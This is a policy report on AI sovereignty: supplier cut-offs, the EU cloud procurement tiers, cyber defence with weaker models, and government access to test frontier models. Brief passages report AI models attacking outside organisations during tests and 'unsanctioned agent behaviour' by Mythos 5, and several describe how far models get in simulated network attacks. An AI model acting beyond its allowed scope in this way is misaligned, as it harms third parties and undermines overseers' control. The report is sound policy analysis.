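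If the hospital had already held a contract with OpenAI, it could have moved its letters to GPT-5.5 that evening. But two American companies are subject to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore suggest having at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback. Using a Chinese online service for patient records would raise serious problems under privacy law, so a European company such as Mistral may be the more realistic second choice.

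Every additional supplier requires another contract and another round of testing. A backup model that has never drafted the hospital's letters may leave out a drug allergy, so the hospital should run some of its letters through the backup every month to find such errors before it has to rely on it.

The most dependable arrangement is an open-weight model already running on machines in the country. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which came out five weeks after the directive. At the price per chip of the large clusters discussed earlier, 64 chips would cost roughly $2–3 million, though a small buyer would pay more and also need staff, power and spare parts. Smaller models need much less hardware.

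A shared national service makes more sense than a cluster for every hospital. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic inference for government and critical infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a country spends $100 million on a service that lasts four years, or $25 million a year. If it expects a 10 percent chance of a serious cut-off each year, the service pays for itself if it prevents at least $250 million of losses per cut-off. The break-even figure should be lower, because the machines can also handle confidential work when there is no cut-off.

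The American government gives its own agencies similar advice. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

### Was the episode too brief to matter?

Sceptics can point out that Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, that its predecessor remained available throughout, and that the government backed down. American companies want foreign customers, and a long ban would have damaged confidence in the whole industry. On this view, a country that builds a national computing service because of what happened in June 2026 is protecting itself against a brief disruption.

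Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a policy instrument once they have shown that it works. A second order could also last longer. In June Anthropic had to cut off its American customers as well, and they had good reason to complain to Washington. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, the next order could apply only to foreigners, and the domestic pressure to lift it would probably be weaker.

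Delay may be a more common problem than sudden withdrawal. When Washington asks a developer to give a new model to vetted partners first, foreign users keep what they already have but must wait while others use something better. The wait hardly matters for writing discharge letters, but it could matter a great deal for a security team whose attackers already have comparable tools. No continuity plan covers this delay, because no service has stopped.

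### If governments restrict open weights too

In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models set off a lobbying fight, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies to defend access to open models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. The leading closed-model developers did not sign, and OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

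An American restriction could not erase weights that a country has already downloaded, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing them locally instead of relying on a hosted service. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls can stop the spread of frontier AI, and the history of encryption supports their view. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dropped the restrictions.

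A cutoff could still do damage in the meantime. American cloud companies might have to stop hosting Chinese models, and Washington could make their removal a condition of the next chip licence, as it has with other Chinese technology. A country that kept its stored model but got no successor would start four to seven months behind the frontier and be 16 to 19 months behind after a year. The stored model would still be good enough for the hospital's letters, but the hospital's security firm would be using it against attackers who had long since switched to newer models.

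## Does preferring domestic systems leave a country less well protected?

Preferring domestic systems can leave a country less well protected, chiefly in work that needs the best available model, such as searching software for unknown flaws. Weaker models are good enough for much everyday cyber defence. The EU's proposed buying rules would still let American companies supply most public bodies, so any loss of protection would probably fall on the most sensitive services. Those services would also be harmed most if access to foreign systems were cut off.

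### How a country limits itself

Suppose a public hospital wants an AI service to check its software for weaknesses, and the best one is American. A buying rule might give domestic bidders extra points or exclude foreign ones. A data-location rule might require the supplier to process the hospital's data inside the country. Foreign companies can often comply by using a local data centre, and OpenAI offers local storage and processing in Europe and Asia. The data-location rule could still interfere with security work if the hospital's security firm normally sends records to specialists abroad.

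Security certification can go further and cover who runs the service. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes two French companies seeking SecNumCloud, France's highest standard for cloud security. S3NS, controlled by the defence group Thales, runs on Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French telecoms and IT firms, runs on Microsoft's. This kind of certification changes who operates the service and which law applies, but much of the technology remains American.

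The last route is through spending rather than rules. If the health ministry has spent its AI budget on a national model, the hospital may be free to buy the American service but unable to pay for it.

### What the EU would require of public buyers

The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US directive. It is part of a technology sovereignty package that also covers chips, open-source software and the use of digital technology in energy. According to the proposal, three non-EU companies hold over 70 percent of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered.

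The act would create four levels of assurance for cloud services. The summary of each level's requirements comes from *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, a note by the law firm Jones Day, reprinted by Mondaq.

| Level | Main requirement | Evidence | Public bodies that must use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stored and processed in the EU | The provider's self-assessment | Those whose work does not help preserve public order |
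| 2 | Independence from non-EU countries, and a transparent software supply chain | Independent audit | Those whose work does, if the state chooses this level |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries | Independent audit | The same |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | Independent audit | The same, for the most critical work |

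Within a year of the act entering into force, each member state would list the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as energy, health, defence and policing. It would assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4 and repeat the exercise at least every two years. The Commission could overrule a level it thought inappropriate. A public body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so.

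Buyers could depart from these rules in three cases: when no recognised service or adequate alternative exists, when a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or when compliance would cost disproportionately more. The wording of the first exception matters most for security. A hospital might argue that a service which finds half as many flaws is inadequate, but the article gives no measure of adequacy, so a cautious procurement officer might not risk using the exception.

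American companies should reach level 1 easily, and those with separate European operations may reach level 2. Level 3 is harder, because the Commission could open it to companies from a foreign country only if that country can neither force them to disrupt a service nor block the supply of state-of-the-art technology. After June 2026, the United States would struggle to meet either condition. Virkkunen has also said that the US CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels difficult to reach.

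The four levels apply to cloud services. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that the proposal leaves open whether the requirements will differ for models that customers reach through a developer's online interface, which is how most organisations use frontier AI. The separate rules on buying AI systems are much less strict. Buyers of innovative AI would have to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to the European industry, but the credit must be "ancillary and not decisive". Governments would also aim to make at least a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases from innovative small and medium-sized firms, and would encourage public bodies to use open-source components.

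None of this is law yet. Two members of the European Parliament, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on 11 November 2026. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they fear that providers will seek labels from whichever country grants them most readily, and want common standards and accredited auditors. Their report is not the Parliament's final position, and the Parliament still has to agree a text with the Council, which represents the member states. Adoption is planned for the last quarter of 2027. On that timetable, the first risk assessments would be due in late 2028, and some public bodies could still be changing provider at the end of 2029.

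Critics disagree about whether the act would do too much or too little. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that opponents, most of them from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Irion's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) expects it to preserve the status quo. Irion is probably right about ordinary public services, where a foreign company needs little more than a European data centre. The charge of discrimination is stronger at levels 3 and 4, where the act deliberately takes the company's nationality into account.

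### A ban, a preference or diverted money

For most public buyers, the act would create a weak preference. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, says foreign cloud companies will be able to supply the public sector in almost all cases if they can show they protect European interests. Private companies could buy what they liked, although the Commission could later impose risk assessments and protective measures on those in critical sectors, such as power.

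Levels 3 and 4 would come much closer to a ban for the activities they covered. The Commission estimates that only 1 percent of public services need level 4. Level 3 could cover many more, depending on what each government decides. South Korea already enforces a strict rule against foreign weights, but the rule applies only to what developers enter in the national contest and doesn't restrict which models a Korean hospital may use.

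Spending on domestic AI may divert money from security, but this is hard to prove. To show a loss of security, someone would have to find a defender who went without a better foreign tool because the money had gone to a domestic one. Governments have published large budgets for domestic AI, but the totals do not include this information. Much of the money probably comes from research and industrial budgets that would never have paid for a hospital's security software.

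There is good evidence that a preference for domestic systems has been proposed and that domestic budgets are large, but not that either has made a country easier to attack.

### What a "sovereign" product contains

A buyer who chooses a product labelled "sovereign" may give up less capability than expected. Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reviewed sovereignty products from five large American companies and from smaller firms around the world, and found that most of the smaller firms' products use foreign technology, such as Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud or a model from a foreign laboratory. A buyer can learn more from the label about where a system runs, and under whose law, than about where its parts come from.

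Foreign parts in a domestic system weaken the protection its buyer is paying for. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US export controls on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an implicit admission that American law still applies to those services.

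The most secure products in the review are "air-gapped" clouds, which use a large provider's technology but have no connection to its global network. Local staff with security clearance run them. If developers agreed to install frontier models on them, a defence ministry could have a strong model and some protection from a sudden cut-off. It would still need the developer for new versions, and the review records doubts about how isolated some of these systems are.

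The review is selective, and one of its authors advises Google. HAI has also received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The review's recommendation that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers suits those companies. But the dependencies are easy to check, and the review warns bluntly that the products could deepen them.

### Which defensive work needs the best model?

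Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a March 2026 report by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, on how well public models could attack a realistic simulation of a company's network. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had made almost no progress. By early 2026, the best model completed more than half of the attack and nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor, though no model finished. A full attempt cost about £65. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. Their attacks were also fairly easy to detect.

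By July, stronger models could finish an attack of this kind. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 included a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

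These tests of attack are also a rough guide to defence, because a defender who looks for weaknesses does much of the same work. Other defensive jobs are less demanding. AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar faults, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet, and a hospital can fix all of these without a frontier model. The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, since the tests did not measure defensive work directly.

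| Task | Likely security cost of a weaker model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting logs and alerts | Small | The work is repetitive, and trailing models can do much of it |
| Deciding which patches to install first | Small | It depends mostly on knowing which systems the organisation runs and exposes |
| Investigating a break-in | Moderate | Most cases are routine, but a skilled intruder leaves a trail that is harder to follow |
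| Rehearsing an attack on one's own network | Large | Weaker models stop well short of where a real attacker might get |
| Finding unknown flaws in one's own software | Large | The best closed models are far ahead at turning flaws into working attacks |

A 2024 IBM study, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, supports the first rows. It found that organisations which made extensive use of AI and automation in security saved over $2 million per breach on average. Their tools were much older than today's open-weight models. Organisations that can afford such tools may also be better run in other ways, so AI may not account for all of the savings.

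Older models can find unknown flaws too. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about. Google says the discovery allowed the flaw to be fixed before anyone exploited it. A model of that generation could presumably do the same today, but attackers can search with newer models, so a defender with an old one will tend to miss the flaws that remain.

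A country without access to the best model still gets some benefit from it. When an American company uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a common operating system, the patch protects users everywhere. The country loses most on software that nobody abroad will check, such as a national identity system or the controls of a particular power grid. But checking that software with a foreign service may mean sending its code to a foreign company. A government could reasonably accept a weaker model on its own machines for its most sensitive code, but for most other code it would probably be safer to use the stronger foreign model to find flaws.

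### Defenders with too few staff

For many organisations, the choice of model is a minor problem. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research by Murphy and Stone on "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money and run old systems. AI strengthens their attackers, but these organisations lack the staff and modern equipment to defend themselves with it. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, likewise expects that AI will first expose organisations that have neglected basic security. Woodward and Rogoyski add that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

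A small hospital with one security specialist would gain little from a better tool that produced 500 more findings, because it needs someone to install the patches. A rule that makes it use a domestic service could still harm it by raising its costs. Meinhardt and colleagues note that sovereign versions of American clouds are more expensive and more complicated to operate, and providers will presumably pass some of the extra cost on to customers. Changing providers would also take up the specialist's time for months.

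Raconteur also warns that the rules could push public institutions towards certified providers that cannot support serious AI work. Governments could reduce this risk by running a shared security service for small public bodies, whose staff would test the tools and help apply the fixes. This service might protect a small hospital better than a preference for domestic systems or a licence for a frontier system would.

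### A permanent periphery, or a tool that can vanish

Anton Leicht argues that pursuing sovereignty leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery", and he would pair domestic models with deals for foreign access. The Tony Blair Institute gives a similar warning about slow adoption and adds that a country without the best systems becomes less able to defend itself. It also expects global providers to give priority to countries with strong, coordinated demand. If that is right, preferring domestic systems could weaken a country's bargaining position by diverting some of its demand from those providers, and the country might then wait longer for each new model.

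Supporters of domestic systems reply that a weaker system under a country's own control is better than a stronger one it could lose access to. Some also argue, as Meyers explains, that buying European is worse in the short term but better in the long term, because suppliers with more customers can grow and become competitive. This is plausible for cloud services but less so for frontier models, where a developer has to increase its spending several-fold each year just to keep up.

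A simple calculation shows when the weaker system wins. Let the best foreign model provide protection worth 1 whenever it is available, and let the domestic model provide *c*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that a share *p* of the year's danger falls in periods when the foreign model is cut off. A country that relies only on the foreign model gets 1 − *p* on average. The domestic model is therefore better only if

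*c* > 1 − *p*

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, or about 5 percent of a year. If the danger of attack were the same all year, a domestic model would have to be at least 95 percent as good to be the better choice. Kimi K3 got 60 percent as far as the leading American models in the simulated attack, and completed it less than a fifth as often. But attacks are most likely during an international crisis, which is also when a cut-off might come. If half of the year's danger fell within the cut-off, a domestic model half as good would be enough.

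The country can also use the foreign model normally and keep the domestic one as a fallback. It then gets (1 − *p*) + *pc*, which is more than *c* whenever the domestic model is weaker. This assumes that the country can afford both, that the fallback can take over immediately, and that using the foreign model does not itself expose secrets. Where those assumptions hold, the fear of a cut-off is a good reason to own a domestic system, but not to use it exclusively.

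The EU proposal would make this combination hard to arrange for the services that need it most. Governments would have to consider using several providers, but at levels 3 and 4 every provider would need to qualify, which would probably rule out the American one unless the buyer could claim an exception. When choosing a level, governments would have to weigh factors including the sensitivity of the data, unlawful foreign access and disruption of the service, but they would not have to weigh the protection lost by using a weaker tool. The Parliament and the Council could add that factor before the act becomes law, and state in the first exception that a security service is not an adequate alternative if it misses many of the flaws that a foreign one would find.

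## Which governments get to test frontier models, and why?

The US government and Britain's AISI can usually test the most capable closed models before release, while most other governments have to wait. AISI got this access by hiring technical staff early and making voluntary agreements with developers. The European Union got access later, after months of political pressure, and its access is probably narrower. Owning a supercomputer or a stake in a national AI company does not seem to have helped any government get access. AISI's access still depends on the US government, which interrupted it in September 2026.

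### Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026. It gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing, but did not release it to the public. Every government therefore had the same reason to want to examine the model at the same time, which makes Mythos Preview a good test of which governments had evaluator access.

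The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results six days later in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

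The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalised for setting off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended organisation. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that includes industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the first simulation could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

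Jimmy Farrell (2026) recounts in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the risk two days after AISI's first results. AISI itself advised installing security updates, controlling access and keeping proper logs. Companies should have been doing this anyway, but the government could now tell them why it had become urgent.

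Other European authorities had much less information. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the BSI learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. The AI Office was also talking to Anthropic, but its director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament in May that the talks had not led to access (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

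Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA, which helps protect American banks and power plants from cyberattacks, did not have the model, even though other parts of the US government were using it.

| Body | Access to Mythos | What it could do | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Mythos Preview, by April | Direct the model to attack simulated networks | Published scores, then tested a newer version in May |
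| BSI (Germany) | None by mid-April | Ask Anthropic about the model | Public warning about national security |
| AI Office (EU) | None by May | Ask Anthropic about the model | Briefing to the European Parliament |
| CISA (US) | None by 21 April | Unclear | None |
| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5, confirmed in September | Use it for defensive work | No findings announced with the access |

### How the EU's cyber agency got access

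ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos only after European institutions had lobbied for it. The European Central Bank called euro-area banks together after learning that Mythos had found flaws in widely used financial software, and finance ministers and the Commission also pressed Anthropic. The technology news site The Next Web credits this combined pressure with changing the company's position.

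Competition between developers may have helped too. In May, while Anthropic was holding back, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new cyber model. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and infrastructure.

In late May, Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, and the two sides argued for months over its type and scope, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one difficulty was how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates an agreement to early June, shortly before the US directive withdrew both new models from foreign users.

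On 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. OpenAI had been quicker to give ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

ENISA's access may also differ in kind from AISI's. In May Anthropic planned to admit it to Project Glasswing, whose members may use Mythos only for defensive purposes (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*). Under those terms ENISA could search European systems for flaws. It is unclear whether ENISA could also measure how far the model gets in a simulated attack, or how easily someone could bypass its safeguards. If it can't, the EU's access is closer to a user's than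 an evaluator's, although the Commission calls it testing.

Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that the lack of access was not a "doomsday", because companies were already using less sophisticated models to patch their software. This is reassuring about ordinary flaws, but less so for a bank that wants to know what Mythos has already found in its software.

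### What earned AISI its place

Britain started early, setting up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million of public money, and recruiting researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch.

The AI Office had more than 125 staff at the time but struggled to recruit specialists. Farrell explains that AISI can offer technical experts twice a normal civil service salary because the government counts the cost as research and development. A simplified approval process also speeds up its hiring. The AI Office employs its technology specialists on contracts that it renews each year for up to six years. Its candidates often took other jobs while waiting for a decision, according to The Decoder.

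Farrell wants the EU to copy the British approach, so he has a reason to stress the contrast. The gap has also narrowed a little. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser. The post opened in late 2024 and was still vacant in April 2026.

AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. Its director, Henry de Zoete, attributes its access to "trusted relationships" in a letter to MPs quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Developers presumably want testers who will find real problems without leaking an unreleased model, so secure facilities and discretion probably matter as well as skill.

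Discretion makes AISI harder to scrutinise. In January 2026 an MP asked which leading developers had given AISI models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models are being tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In September the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request. Parliament therefore knows little about AISI's access beyond what AISI and the developers choose to disclose.

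### Did computers or a national champion help?

Britain has both a testing institute and a computing programme, so its success in getting to test frontier models is not enough to establish whether computing power mattered. The timing suggests that it mattered little, because AISI has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, while the government launched its fund for domestic AI companies only in 2026.

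Other countries provide a better test of whether national AI capacity secures access to frontier models. Germany hosts JUPITER, a much larger machine than Britain's Isambard-AI, yet the BSI could not test Mythos Preview. France owns shares in Mistral and has had an AI evaluation institute, INESIA, since early 2025. But according to a Bloomberg report that Heise cites, ENISA was the first EU authority with access to Mythos, so no French authority can have had it earlier. South Korea has several national developers, subsidised chips and an AI Safety Institute, but by August 2026 the institute had not tested any model before release.

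A supercomputer is little help in testing a closed model, which normally runs on the developer's machines. Testers need a budget for queries, realistic targets and people who can interpret the results. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks, or up to a billion for a set of ten. Computing power matters more for large open-weight models, which testers have to run themselves.

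The French and Korean examples also show that founding an institute is not enough. AISI probably benefited from an early start, staff whom developers respected and good relations with the United States, but a few countries are too small a sample to show how much each mattered. Developers are also unlikely to give an unreleased model to dozens of governments, so a country that copied AISI today might not get the same access.

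Supporters of domestic capacity could still point to AISI's recruits, since a strong local industry gives a testing body more people to hire, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. DeepMind began as a private company, not as part of a national programme, but a public tester could also hire engineers from such a programme if it could afford their salaries.

### Washington goes first

The US government's testing body has much less funding than AISI. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Trump administration has since changed the name again to include "Super Intelligence".

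CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press investigation published in La Nación. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and CAISI has had only an acting director since. It has also stopped publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally, which worries critics who want technical findings kept apart from politics. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money.

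American testers can still go first because the developers are American. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. A senior official told POLITICO that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

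Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AISI, and released it on 1 September to a group of American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that month.

The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, since a new model may find flaws in government software that nobody has had time to fix. But if CAISI is slow, AISI may not get to test the models before release, even though British testers may notice a weakness that American ones have missed.

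The US administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan then said that AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Washington had interrupted that access with a request and restored it by withdrawing the request, so it could easily interrupt access to the next model in the same way.

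### The AI Office's legal powers

The EU can demand access by law. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and other information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also investigate systemic risks under that article, request access to the model through the developer's interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

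Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). A developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August (Mätzler dates them to the 24th, Mondaq to the 29th). Some covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mätzler, whose law firm represents developers, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". This is the milder form, as the Commission can also request information by formal decision.

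In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies it had asked. Both had admitted that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has not yet evaluated any model under Article 92.

These powers may still have helped ENISA. In May a Commission spokesman said that once the powers took effect, the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos if needed. ENISA got access less than six weeks after they took effect. But Anthropic had made its offer in May, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement", so the threat of enforcement may have mattered less than the lobbying.

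Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model before release. Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, told POLITICO that the EU had little say over Mythos in April because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. Farrell argues that the Act applies as early as pre-training if the developer plans to offer the model in the EU. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

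If the official is right, the AI Office usually gains its power over a model after the best time to test it for safety. The office would also have little power over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic first offered only to American organisations.

### Testing budgets and computing budgets

Testing is cheap compared with the computing governments are paying for. If CAISI's $10 million is an eighth of AISI's budget, AISI costs about $80 million a year, or around 2 percent of the price of a 100,000-chip cluster.

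| | Money for testing | Money for computing or developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK | About $80 million a year for AISI | £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit |
| EU | €9 million tender for outside evaluations, plus AI Office staff | €1 billion committed to gigafactories |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute | C$2 billion computing strategy |

The table allows only rough comparisons because the periods differ and the British unit buys stakes in companies as well as supporting them in other ways. Canada's funding for its institute is 2.5 percent of its funding for computing. Britain funds its testers more generously, since £500 million would pay for AISI for about eight years at $1.30 to the pound.

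The EU's €9 million evaluation tender understates its spending on testing because it leaves out salaries. If the AI Office's 125 staff cost €120,000 each a year, they add €15 million, though many of them do not test models. The EU would pay the gigafactories about €200 million a year for five years. Spending 5 percent of that on testing instead would provide €10 million a year, more than the whole tender. More money would help the AI Office only if it could also offer specialists better pay and longer contracts.

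### Permission or a legal right?

Voluntary access has so far produced better tests than legal access, because AISI gets models earlier and has the staff to test them. AISI has published evidence of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, even though relying on a developer's goodwill might tempt a tester to soften its findings. The greater weakness of voluntary access is that a developer can refuse it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

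A legal right to test models makes refusal expensive for developers, but it is of little use without people who know what to test. The AI Office could hire outside experts. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can get source code, training data and saved versions of models from different points in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is more access than AISI or ENISA is publicly known to receive. But OpenAI chose these evaluators and could limit their access or end the agreements. If the AI Office appointed similar experts under Article 92, the developer could not dismiss them.

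European law could still conflict with American law. If the US Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could test a model, the AI Office could fine the developer for refusing access but could not grant the licence. An American company would probably comply with the US rule and challenge the fine in court.

Britain has considered its own legal right to test models. In June 2025 an MP asked whether the government would make testing before release mandatory, and in July the minister Feryal Clark pointed to planned AI legislation in reply (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). AISI's access was still voluntary when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than a year later. A law could have given AISI grounds to insist on access if Anthropic wanted to sell the model in Britain, but it might also lead developers to share only what the law required.

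## Do national programmes strengthen or split shared testing?

National programmes have strengthened shared testing a little so far. Public research bodies have supplied languages, test questions and people for three international exercises, but no developer is publicly known to have submitted a national model to one. Secrecy and competing national standards could split shared testing. Both exist, but neither is documented to have led two countries to opposite verdicts on the same model. The last published exercise dates from July 2025, and governments started 92 new programmes in the twelve months starting that July.

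### One model, three scores

In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about short passages. Some questions have no answer in the passage, so the test shows how readily a model makes one up. The institutes used the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Institute | Worked examples in the prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
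|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

If a regulator had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the other two. The American and British margins of error were both below half a point, so chance does not explain the gap of more than nine points between their scores. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American team had spent extra time improving its instructions.

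Both approaches are valid. The British score is closer to what a casual user gets from the model, while the American score is probably closer to what a determined user can get, which matters most when testing for dangerous capabilities.

The institutes also got different results on a set of school mathematics problems, where Singapore's score of 89.9 was more than six points below the American one. The teams shared their code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers in different ways. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2, almost the same as the American 96.4. If Singapore had tested the model alone, it would have had little reason to look for the problem.

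### What the Network can and cannot require

The three institutes were working within the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops "safety", but the joint exercises had focused on testing methods from the start.

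The Network organises tests and publishes guidance. As far as is publicly known, it cannot demand a model from a developer, delay a release or make a member act on a result. National law rarely provides these powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier developer. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of their evaluation bodies can act on what they find.

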